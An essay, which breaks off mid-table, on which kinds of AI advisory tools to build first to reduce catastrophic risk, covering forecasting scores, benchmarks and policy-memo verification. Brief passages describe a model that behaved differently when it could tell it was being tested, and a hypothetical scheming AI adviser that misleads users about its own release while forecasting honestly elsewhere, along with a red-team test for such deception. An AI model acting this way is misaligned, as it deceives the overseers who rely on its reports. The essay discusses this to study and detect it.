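# Which kinds of AI advice to develop first to reduce catastrophic risk

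## What is being chosen, by whom, and on what criteria

An AI advisory tool is an AI system that gives judgement or analysis to a person or institution that then decides. Examples include a program that estimates the chance of a war next year and a chatbot that compares two draft laws for a minister's staff. The term excludes systems that write software or steer laboratory robots. Interest in these tools comes partly from people who work on catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. *Project ideas* (2024), written by Lukas Finnveden for Forethought, a research group that studies very rapid AI progress, argues that very few people want AI systems to seize power, so most of the risk of that happening comes from somebody underestimating a real danger, and that advice people trusted could correct the estimate.

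A foundation with a few million dollars, a team inside an AI company or a government unit with a handful of analysts can help develop one or two tools, and has to choose which subject they should advise on first. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, lists the main ways to get a tool built and used sooner: collect training data and write performance tests, build software around an existing model, direct computing power to the tool, and remove obstacles to its use. A foundation can pay for data and tests, an AI company controls the computing power, and a government controls what its own officials adopt. The company's share of the influence will probably grow because, as Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out, once AI systems do most of the development work, whoever uses enough computing power can build strong tools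 quickly.

### One decision, five kinds of advice

The choice is among five domains of AI advice: forecasting, governance policy analysis, macrostrategy, moral philosophy and decision analysis. A single decision can require all five, such as an AI company's decision about whether to release a model good enough to speed up AI research itself.

The case resembles real situations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it. In its *Review of the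 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have worried that their strongest internal models could become too capable to release safely, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, which relays reporting by Axios. The article also reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026.

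Forecasting means giving probabilities that stated events will happen by a stated date. Here the company wants the chance that somebody uses the model to do serious harm within a year of release. "Serious harm" is too vague to forecast, so the first step is to replace it with something like "a cyberattack that cuts off power to a million people for a day". (That is far short of a catastrophe, the chance of which would need a separate and much harder forecast.) Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool that would turn a plain question into several precise ones, look up comparable past cases, produce probabilities and explain where the precise questions differ from what the user meant. The company needs a forecast for each option: general release, release to vetted customers, and no release.

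Governance policy analysis compares laws, rules, treaties and company policies for AI by their likely effects and feasibility. In the release case, it compares rules about who may use the model and under what conditions. The options go beyond releasing the model or not, since a company can keep a model from the public and still use it for its own research. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, would allow companies to use only publicly released models for internal research, so that outsiders could see what insiders had. Brinton thinks the rule would leave the companies' revenue and the American lead over China largely intact, but concedes that it would not slow AI enough on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes a broader law with mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators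 embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. A policy tool would have to predict how companies would respond to each proposal. Under Brinton's rule, a company with a promising but dangerous model could hold back its own research, or persuade itself that the model was safe enough for the public.

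All of this assumes that faster AI research is something to manage. Whether it is desirable at all is a question for macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale developments and actions most affect humanity's long-run future and in what order to tackle them. Amodei gives a qualified yes. He argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but that the current period is dangerous enough to call for slowing down. A LessWrong essay, *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion*, suggests that AI advisers might disagree. If they became good enough at strategy, they might recognize that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous while nobody is good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy, and might help humans arrange a pause. A company that took this advice would not train the model, so it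 would not have to decide whether to release it.

80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, defines the field more broadly. It includes scenarios for how an intelligence explosion might unfold (a period in which AI improves AI so fast that its abilities leap ahead) and the question of which moral theories are right for judging how well the world is going. That question belongs more naturally to moral philosophy, which is reasoning about what is good, right or owed, including which beings count morally. For the company, the question is whose interests to consider in the decision. Customers who would gain from the model count, and so do the possible victims of its misuse. People not yet born are a harder case, and the AI systems themselves are harder still. Finnveden lists which digital minds deserve moral consideration,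 and how to treat them, as a potentially urgent question. If copies of the model had interests of their own, general release would create many more beings with a stake in the outcome.

Decision analysis structures a choice into options, probabilities, outcomes and values so that the best option can be calculated and tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that the forecasting tool puts the chance of serious misuse within a year at 2% after general release and at 0.5% after release to vetted customers. General release then adds 1.5 percentage points of risk. Write H for the harm of one such misuse and B for the extra benefit of releasing to everybody. General release comes out ahead only if

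B > 0.015 × H,

that is, only if the harm is less than about 67 times the benefit. Now test the result. If the figure for vetted customers should have been 1.5%, the added risk shrinks to half a percentage point, and the company could accept a harm up to 200 times the benefit. So it is worth paying for a better estimate of that number.

The inequality also depends on inputs from outside decision analysis, and a decision-analysis tool with poor inputs would produce a precise answer to the wrong question. Whether H is 20 times B or 2,000 times B depends largely on whose interests count, which no forecast can settle. The list of options comes from policy analysis. A macrostrategist might object that the calculation omits its largest term, the effect of release on the speed of everyone else's AI research.

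### Five questions for the chooser

80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* advises people to favour tools that the market neglects, that are unlikely to drive dangerous AI capabilities, and that serve good purposes more than bad ones or resist misuse. That list covers neglect and misuse. It has no entry for whether anyone could tell that a tool works, how much depends on the decisions it informs, or when those decisions fall. With these added there are five criteria:

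- Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can tell good advice from bad. The chooser asks: if this tool were wrong, who would find out, and how soon? In the release case the answer may be "nobody, until too late". Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), also by Finnveden, observes that it is easier to measure whether a developer has built a powerful technology than whether a forecast that its release will cause an irreversible catastrophe is correct.
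- Stakes are the amount of catastrophic risk that depends on the decisions a tool would inform. How much would the risk change if those decisions went well instead of badly?
- Timing turns on the decision window, the period in which a decision is still open and advice can change it. Will the tool be good enough, and in use, before the window closes?
- Dual-use risk is the chance that a tool built to reduce risk also helps harmful actors, misaligned AI systems (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) or dangerous AI development. Who else would want this tool, and for what?
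- Neglectedness is how little effort a domain would receive without the extra effort being considered. What would happen if the chooser did nothing? Trading firms, for example, will pay for some kinds of forecasts anyway.

A very bad answer to one question can cancel good answers to the others. For example, flawless advice on a release decision is of little use if it arrives a month after the release.

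### Why the order of arrival matters

One objection to funding any of this work is that general AI progress will eventually improve all of these domains, so a funder could save the money and wait. Finnveden's 2024 project list treats the prospect of AI helping to solve the hard questions later as one of the best arguments against working on them now. Finnveden replies that nobody knows whether AI will become good at analysing a problem before or after it becomes capable enough to cause it.

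Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt base their case on that uncertainty. They accept that market forces will deliver most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, and that extra effort will hardly ever bring one forward by decades. It may bring the most commercially attractive tools forward by weeks or a few months, and tools that are harder to imagine or sell by many months or even years. But when AI is improving quickly, its capabilities can change a lot in a few months. A little extra effort can also reverse the order in which two capabilities arrive, so that the one that reduces a risk comes before the one that creates it.

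Suppose a model that can dramatically speed up AI research will arrive in month 12, and a tool that can give sound advice about releasing it would arrive by default in month 14. Developing the tool three months faster would bring it to month 11, so the company would have the advice when it needs it. The same speed-up would help much less with a tool due in month 6, which would have been in time anyway, or one due in month 30, which would still be late. The value of a speed-up therefore depends on when the tool would otherwise arrive relative to the model, as well as on the length of the speed-up. Anyone choosing which tools to speed up needs rough estimates of both dates, which in practice are guesses.

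Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that a gain the market soon erases can still be vital if it comes at a crucial moment. Speeding up a useful technology also has a practical advantage over delaying a dangerous one, because a small team can do it without permission, while delay tends to need wide agreement. Differential technology development means influencing the order in which technologies appear so as to make the world safer.

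This is mostly reasoning about rates of progress, with little historical evidence. The nearest precedent in 80,000 Hours' guide to decision-making tools is the COVID-19 vaccines. The underlying mRNA technology was proven by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. This is good evidence that useful things can sit unbuilt for years, but weaker evidence on whether a modest extra effort would have closed the gap.

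The argument also fits some applications better than others. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the promising applications into three clusters. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting, fact-checking and philosophy, help people see what is true and what is coming. Coordination-enabling applications help groups reach and keep agreements through automated negotiation, treaty verification, and monitoring that reveals a specific danger without exposing everything else. Risk-targeted applications address a particular threat directly, for example by automating safety research, strengthening information security or screening for pandemic pathogens.

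The five advisory domains fall mainly in the epistemic cluster, which includes forecasting and philosophy by name. It does not name policy analysis or macrostrategy, but Finnveden's essay on AI for epistemics groups forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as "understanding", in contrast to building new technologies. Decision analysis is on neither list, and the closest match is an example that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mention in passing, AI that helps people avoid big mistakes in their decisions. Policy analysis also falls partly outside this cluster, since a tool that compares draft treaties does some of the work of helping to negotiate one.

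AI advice in the five domains has to be ready in time, but it reduces risk only if someone acts on it. A pathogen-screening system that is ready in time, by contrast, can stop a dangerous DNA order by itself.

### A domain is not a user

A funder who chooses forecasting must also decide who the forecasts are for. A company's board that receives a misuse forecast may delay a release. A regulator could use the same forecast to write a rule for every company, and a competitor could use it to estimate how long the company will delay.

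The value of AI advice can depend heavily on who receives it, as a recent release shows. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* says that OpenAI found its model Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Testers found that around half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. 80,000 Hours blames competition, because every week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. The piece argues for outside rules, and OpenAI would presumably tell the story differently. But if the account is roughly right, OpenAI already knew that the model's safety was uncertain, and a better forecast might not have changed its decision.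 The same forecast might have been much more useful to a government that could bind all the competitors at once.

Finnveden nonetheless wants AI companies and governments to be among the first users, because they will have access to the strongest models when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy, and their decisions will most need to be well informed. Finnveden tentatively suggests that developers improve the tools outside government first, because working with officials brings more friction. If the tools become powerful enough, Finnveden adds, it could be essential for companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can check the others. Forethought raises a similar concern in its sketches of forecasting and scenario tools. If more computing power keeps improving foresight, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else, and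 the tools are most likely to do good if many people have them.

According to the same sketches, even the right institution will only use a tool if a particular person or group inside it wants the tool enough to stake their reputation and part of the budget on it. In the release case, that might be the head of a safety team who has to sign off on the model. A builder would benefit from finding out what that person needs before choosing what to build.

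## Verifiability of forecasts: advice that events later score

People who stake their reputation on an advisory tool will want to know how often it has been right. If the tool makes forecasts, they can find out, because once a forecast's deadline passes, the event has either happened or not. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the scoring of expert predictions, ties a forecast to some objective measure, sets a deadline and waits.

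### The Brier score

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. Let p be the probability the forecaster gave, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is

(p − o)²,

and lower is better. Someone who gives 100% to an event that happens scores 0, and someone who gives 100% to an event that does not happen scores 1. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

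Suppose two people forecast three events that matter to the AI company in the release case (the figures are invented):

| Question | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Score | Bold forecaster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a rival release a comparable model within six months? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will the legislature pass a law on releases this year? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
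| Will police link a major cyberattack to the model within six months? | No | 10% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average | | | 0.047 | | 0.165 |

The bold forecaster came closer on two of the three questions but still lost badly, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident miss heavily. A serious comparison needs many more questions, since one different outcome would have reversed this result. If police had linked an attack to the model, the averages would have been 0.313 for the cautious forecaster and 0.032 for the bold one.

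Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by shading their answers. If the true chance of an event is q, someone who answers p can expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, the Brier score they should expect, where lower is better, is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

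The same formula barely penalizes some errors that matter for catastrophic risk. In the release example, moving one misuse forecast from 0.5% to 1.5% tripled the harm that the company could accept. Yet an error of that size worsens a forecaster's score by only 0.01², or 0.0001, on average. A tool could make errors like this all the time and stay near the top of a leaderboard.

### AI against the best human forecasters

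Superforecasters are the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and the other half come from platforms where people bet on events or pool their predictions. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster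 median (one-sided p = 0.41, so chance alone would often produce such a gap between equally good forecasters). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the median, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

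The institute itself warns that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. It adds that results can shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the data are better evidence of parity than of an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied a week later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but several of its objections are good. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better than individuals. A sports database could settle some of the "market questions", such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. ForecastBench also shows entrants a recent market price for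 each market question, so a system that simply repeats the price will look skilled as long as the market forecasts well. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checks the copying problem against the benchmark's data. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and answering 50% to everything scores 50. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both below the score for copying it exactly.

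Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecaster median, at 75.6, came closest to beating the market. Each meets the threshold if tested on its own, which Dominus thinks is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. So copying may explain much of the leaderboard, but probably not the top of it. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Their market score is based on only 57 resolved questions, all of which they answered on one day in July 2024.

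A forecaster's score on the index can change even when their forecasts don't, because the scale moves with the difficulty of the whole pool of questions. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Their score fell by almost five points over the next four months, though their forecasts had not changed.

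Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest that avoids the problem of the old human baseline. Ten professional forecasters and a large field of bots answer the same questions in the same months. The organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots, though a bot can presumably still look up betting markets elsewhere. The spring 2026 contest had 99 shared questions, on matters such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries. Metaculus pooled the ten professionals' forecasts and, separately, those of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. The bot team finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 points ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team was 20.03 points behind.

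*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead was down to 0.26 points by summer, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which is no evidence of a difference in either direction. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. The two latest seasons no longer support the claim in Good Judgment's July reply that Metaculus's professionals were leading "by a large margin".

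The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, open to anyone. In the cup that ended in September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times article, one person built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, however. De Neufville (2026) works with a company that builds AI forecasters and so has a reason to play up such wins, but compares them to exhibition results in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

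The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. A new round of testing against superforecasters might change this estimate slightly in either direction, but AI systems no longer trail far behind.

### What happens beyond a year

Finnveden's essay for Forethought on AI for epistemics divides forecasting into three horizons, according to how much data there is to learn from.

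Data is nearly unlimited for short-term forecasts, such as what tomorrow's newspaper will report. AI systems can write the questions, forecast the answers and check them against the next day's paper. A model that trains on enough of these forecasts can learn rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.

Over a medium horizon (one to twelve months), too few questions resolve for that. But developers can tell different systems to use different strategies, see which strategies produce the best forecasts, and teach those to later models.

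For forecasts more than a year ahead, Finnveden expects developers to have no ground truth to train on. A developer could wait three years for an answer, but by then hardly anybody would be using the model. Developers would have to rely on human feedback instead, which is only as good as the humans' sense of what a sound forecast looks like. Finnveden proposes improving that sense by studying which kinds of reasoning work over the medium horizon. If arguments from analogy do badly over six months, for example, people should be wary of them over twenty years. Humans have to be able to understand such a lesson, since otherwise they can't judge whether it still applies.

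Testing on past events avoids waiting for forecasts to resolve. The developer gives a model only information from before some date, asks what happened next and compares the answer with history. Startups already do this to see how a change in instructions would have altered old forecasts. The main difficulty is leakage, where the model's data includes information from after that date. An election result can't test a model's forecasting if the model's data already contains it, and publishers update old web pages in ways that reveal later events. Finnveden notes that Halawi and colleagues dealt with this by restricting their system to a few websites with dependable dates, which excluded most of the web.

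A model trained only on old data would allow a much better test. Finnveden would like one whose training data stops 3, 30, or possibly 300 years ago, so that researchers could score its forecasts over whole decades. A developer could train a model on text in date order and save copies along the way, but would have to commit to this before starting an expensive training run. There is too little old text for the longest gaps, so newer models would have to generate the rest, and their text might include information about the present.

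Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, still describes removing modern knowledge from an AI as a dream experiment. The only encouraging result it mentions on long-range accuracy is a study of 25-year forecasts made by humans. In the Hindustan Times article, a forecaster at Mantic, a British startup, says human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but nobody has tested that rigorously either.

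*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) provides some evidence on longer-range AI forecasts, using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast events between turns 90 and 270. For nine models that the researchers examined closely, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at the nearest horizon to 0.264 at the furthest. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at the furthest horizon.

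They also missed bad outcomes. In a related analysis, the model gave civilisations' treasuries a one-in-ten chance of falling below a certain level, but at the furthest horizons they did so about half the time. That error is worrying for anyone who wants to use AI to forecast disasters, though Freeciv has fixed rules and rather mechanical opponents, and the real world may be harder to forecast in some places and easier in others.

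### Rare catastrophes and disputed terms

No amount of waiting would settle some disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

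Suppose somebody starts out thinking that each group is equally likely to be right, and 2100 arrives without a catastrophe. The sceptics had given that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group 80%, so the observer should now favour the sceptics by

0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.80) ≈ 56%.

Seventy-five years without a catastrophe would raise this observer's confidence from 50% to 56%. If the catastrophe happens, nobody may be left to score the forecast.

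The Forecasting Research Institute has nevertheless started to automate such forecasts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the chance of various disasters. Part of its case for trusting these estimates is that the best models approach superforecaster accuracy, but that finding is about short-range questions. Harford reports that the models put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These estimates may be sensible, but the ForecastBench record gives little reason to prefer them to estimates several times higher.

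Harford thinks AIRO can be partly checked because it also covers much smaller losses, down to a thousand lives, which people can observe. If small AI disasters turn out far more common than the models forecast, the models' estimates for large ones should lose credibility too. A run of accurate forecasts for small disasters would be less reassuring, because a system might cause few accidents until it was capable of causing a very big one.

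*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted with a new preface in October 2026, argues that no validated model or method produces these probabilities, and that policymakers should not treat them like other forecasts. The essay supports forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises the institute's panel of AI experts. It is right about validation, but governments cannot avoid relying on an estimate because, as de Neufville observes, every decision implicitly contains a forecast. A government that ignores a risk is acting as if the probability were very small, which is also an unvalidated estimate.

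Forecasting skill in one subject may also not carry over to another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, and the general public underestimated it most. In summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September, so that forecast's Brier score is 0.9025. A single 5% event is weak evidence of poor forecasting, and some experts regard the run of misses as one correlated failure. But almost every forecast of catastrophic risk from AI depends on the pace of AI progress, so a biased estimate of that pace badly distorts them.

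Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the reverse weakness in people known for good forecasts about AI, who did well on technical progress but much worse on politics and geopolitics. Nardo expects politics and geopolitics to matter increasingly to how AI turns out. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed (2025)* found that adding news articles improved AI models' forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events.

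The same paper describes "definition drift", in which a model ends up answering a slightly different question from the one asked. Long-range questions are prone to this because their terms are often loose. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) tried out an AI forecaster on a question prompted by a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Most people with a cold never see a doctor, so it would be hard to establish even afterwards whether colds had halved. It would be no easier to establish whether an "AI-caused catastrophe" had occurred. If two states go to war after an AI system misreads a radar signal, reasonable judges could disagree about the cause, and a forecaster's score would depend on which judge decided.

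### Forecasts about actions nobody takes

The company's misuse forecasts for its three release options are conditional forecasts, each giving the chance of misuse if the company chooses that option. Because it will choose only one, the forecasts for the other two will never be scored. If it releases the model only to vetted customers, nobody will learn whether 2% was the right figure for general release, even though the decision depended on that figure.

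AI systems may also be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap when it tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They would not guess how it compared with an average smart person.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Companies tend to give general release to models that did well in safety tests, so misuse after general release might be rare, and a forecaster who said so would score well. But a company deciding whether to release a particular model wants to know what would happen if it did, whatever the tests found. Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the chance of Y in cases where X happens, and P(Y | do(X)) for the chance of Y if somebody makes X happen. The company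 needs P(Y | do(X)) to make its decision, but ordinary forecasting contests can score only P(Y | X).

One remedy is to forecast outcomes under many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI. Astral Codex Ten says at least one company tries something like it, but there are no studies of how well it works.

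Researchers have found two ways to score such forecasts, both with narrow uses. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game of Freeciv, changed one thing (a civilisation's form of government, or 500 extra pieces of gold), and continued both versions, so each had a real outcome. Learning about the change slightly improved the nine models' forecasts on average. The researchers describe this part of their work as a demonstration.

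*No Note Is an Island (2026)* studies real policy changes in the fact-checking system of the Chinese social network Weibo. It used a statistical model and data from before each change to estimate what users would have done without the change. Forecasts could then be scored against the difference between that estimate and what users actually did. All 40 questions were about the same five policy changes, and each answer used for scoring is itself an estimate. The method also needs a steady stream of earlier data, which does not exist for the first release of a model that can speed up AI research.

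### What a chooser can infer from a good record

A forecasting tool with a strong short-range record can find evidence, weigh it and turn it into sensible probabilities for ordinary events over the next few months. The company in the release case could use it to estimate whether a rival will launch a similar model by June or whether a bill will pass this session. According to the Hindustan Times article, a superforecaster panel costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one commercial AI forecaster costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

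Besides a leaderboard position, the chooser should ask how well the tool does on market questions when it cannot see the price. The chooser should also ask whether the tool is calibrated at low probabilities, meaning that events to which it gives 2% happen about 2% of the time. Checking this calibration takes a lot of questions. Over 500 questions, a true rate of 2% would produce about ten events and a true rate of 0.5% would produce two or three, which is just about enough to tell the rates apart. Suitable questions exist, since the price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100 in half of ForecastBench's market questions.

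Forecast accuracy can also vary by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions. Pooled human forecasts matched the actual frequency of events well overall, but had systematic biases in some highly consequential areas. Someone who cares about biosecurity should therefore look at the track record on biosecurity, even if it is short.

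A good record on short-range forecasts would not validate an estimate of extinction risk by 2050 or a comparison of untried policies. Decision-makers have to judge those by their reasoning, as with any other expert advice. A good record makes that reasoning worth reading carefully, but it is only weak support for the conclusion.

Another risk is that an AI system with goals of its own could forecast honestly on thousands of routine questions but mislead its users on the one that mattered to it, such as whether its own release would be safe. Scoring more routine questions would not reduce this risk. Finnveden suggests testing for it by having a red team make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible on medium-range questions, then checking whether the people who receive the advice notice. If they do not, Finnveden argues, they should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead them about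 long-range questions, and probably about short-range ones in rare, high-stakes situations that it could recognise.

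## Verifiability of policy and decision analysis: advice that can be checked in part

A policy memo usually contains a few forecasts, which reviewers can score once the outcomes are known. It also contains claims about what the law requires, what happened in other countries and which result would be best. Nobody can summarize such a memo in one accuracy figure, but a reviewer can check some of its claims individually the same day.

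### A policy memo in pieces

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025 to control which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI technology. It sorted countries into three groups and capped the number of advanced chips that most of them could import. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would revoke the framework. Suppose that back in January a senator's staff had asked an AI tool for a memo on it. The memo might have contained these claims (invented for illustration):

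| Kind of claim | Example | How to check it | Time needed | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law requires | Most countries face a cap on imports of advanced chips | Read the rule and ask a lawyer | Hours | How officials will apply vague clauses |
| What happened elsewhere | Smugglers got around earlier limits on chip sales to China | Search court records, trade data and news reports | Days or weeks | Smuggling that nobody detected, and whether the earlier case is a good guide |
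| What the rule would cause | The caps will keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries | Wait, then compare events with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise | Years | What would really have happened otherwise |
| What is politically feasible | The next administration will keep the framework | Wait for its decision | Four months, as it turned out | Proposals that nobody tries because an adviser called them hopeless |
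| Which outcome is better | A longer American lead is worth some damage to relations with friendly countries | Check that the memo names the trade-off and whose interests count | Minutes | Whether the judgement is right |

The legal claims seem safest because anyone can compare them with the rule, though this check catches a misquoted clause more easily than a missing one. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several chatbots the same detailed checklist for analysing the framework. ChatGPT and Claude identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits. Grok still treated it mainly as an export control and missed the safety and oversight provisions. A staff member who read only Grok's analysis might have found no false sentence in it, despite these omissions. The models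 differed in much the same way across 883 other documents on AI governance.

AI is of limited help with this checking. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness, which allowed for partial inaccuracies and unsupported assertions. The systems were right 48% to 54% of the time, which is well above guessing but too low to rely on, at least without the modifications the researchers recommend. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar result for 15 models and more than 6,000 political claims that professional fact-checkers had rated. The models did poorly even with web search, but better when researchers gave them selected evidence. A chooser who wants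 automatic fact-checks should therefore give the model the relevant documents.

The senator would probably care most about what the framework would have caused, which nobody will ever know because it never took full effect. Even when a rule survives, its consequences can remain unknown. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that the consequences of a diplomatic decision may take months or years to appear and are hard to trace to any one choice. Governments also hide their preferences and deliberately mislead each other. Researchers can simulate a policy instead, as *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) does with language models, though it argues that simulations should support decision-makers and never replace them. A simulation can show that a conclusion follows from assumptions about how companies behave,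 but those assumptions need separate evidence.

Judgements about which outcome is better have no equivalent check. Pozniak and Sania call defining success in foreign policy "partly a political act", since governments pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and their own survival at once. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that two people who accept identical forecasts can reasonably choose differently, because they want different things or face different constraints. A tool can at least make its priorities visible. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) do this in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* by scoring how strongly a proposal emphasises each of several goals, though they do not score whether the proposal would work.

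Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* argues that agencies should use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the work. Applied strictly, that rule would confine AI to the first two rows of the table. The rule is sensible for an agency that has to defend its decisions in court, but it seems too strict in general, because officials already take advice on causes and values from human advisers whose claims they can't verify either. For those claims, it is more useful to compare the AI's memo with the one the staff would otherwise have written.

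### The steps of a decision analysis

The misuse calculation in the release case followed the usual steps of a decision analysis: list the options, assign probabilities, value the outcomes, calculate, and vary the inputs.

Software can check the calculation instantly, and it can also check that the probabilities are coherent, meaning that they do not contradict one another. Suppose the tool gives the AI company a 1.5% chance of a serious cyberattack and a 1% chance of a serious biological attack, and these are the only two kinds of serious misuse. The chance of at least one attack must then be between 1.5% (if the biological attack happens only alongside the cyberattack) and 2.5% (if the two never happen together). If the tool put it at 3%, a short script could catch the contradiction without anyone knowing the true figures. But the script could not detect that all the probabilities were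 ten times too low, because they would still be coherent.

Missing options are harder to catch. Count the extra benefit of general release, compared with release to vetted customers, as 1 and the harm of serious misuse as 100. Leave aside the option of no release. With invented figures, the analysis looks like this:

| Option | Extra benefit | Chance of misuse | Expected harm | Net value |
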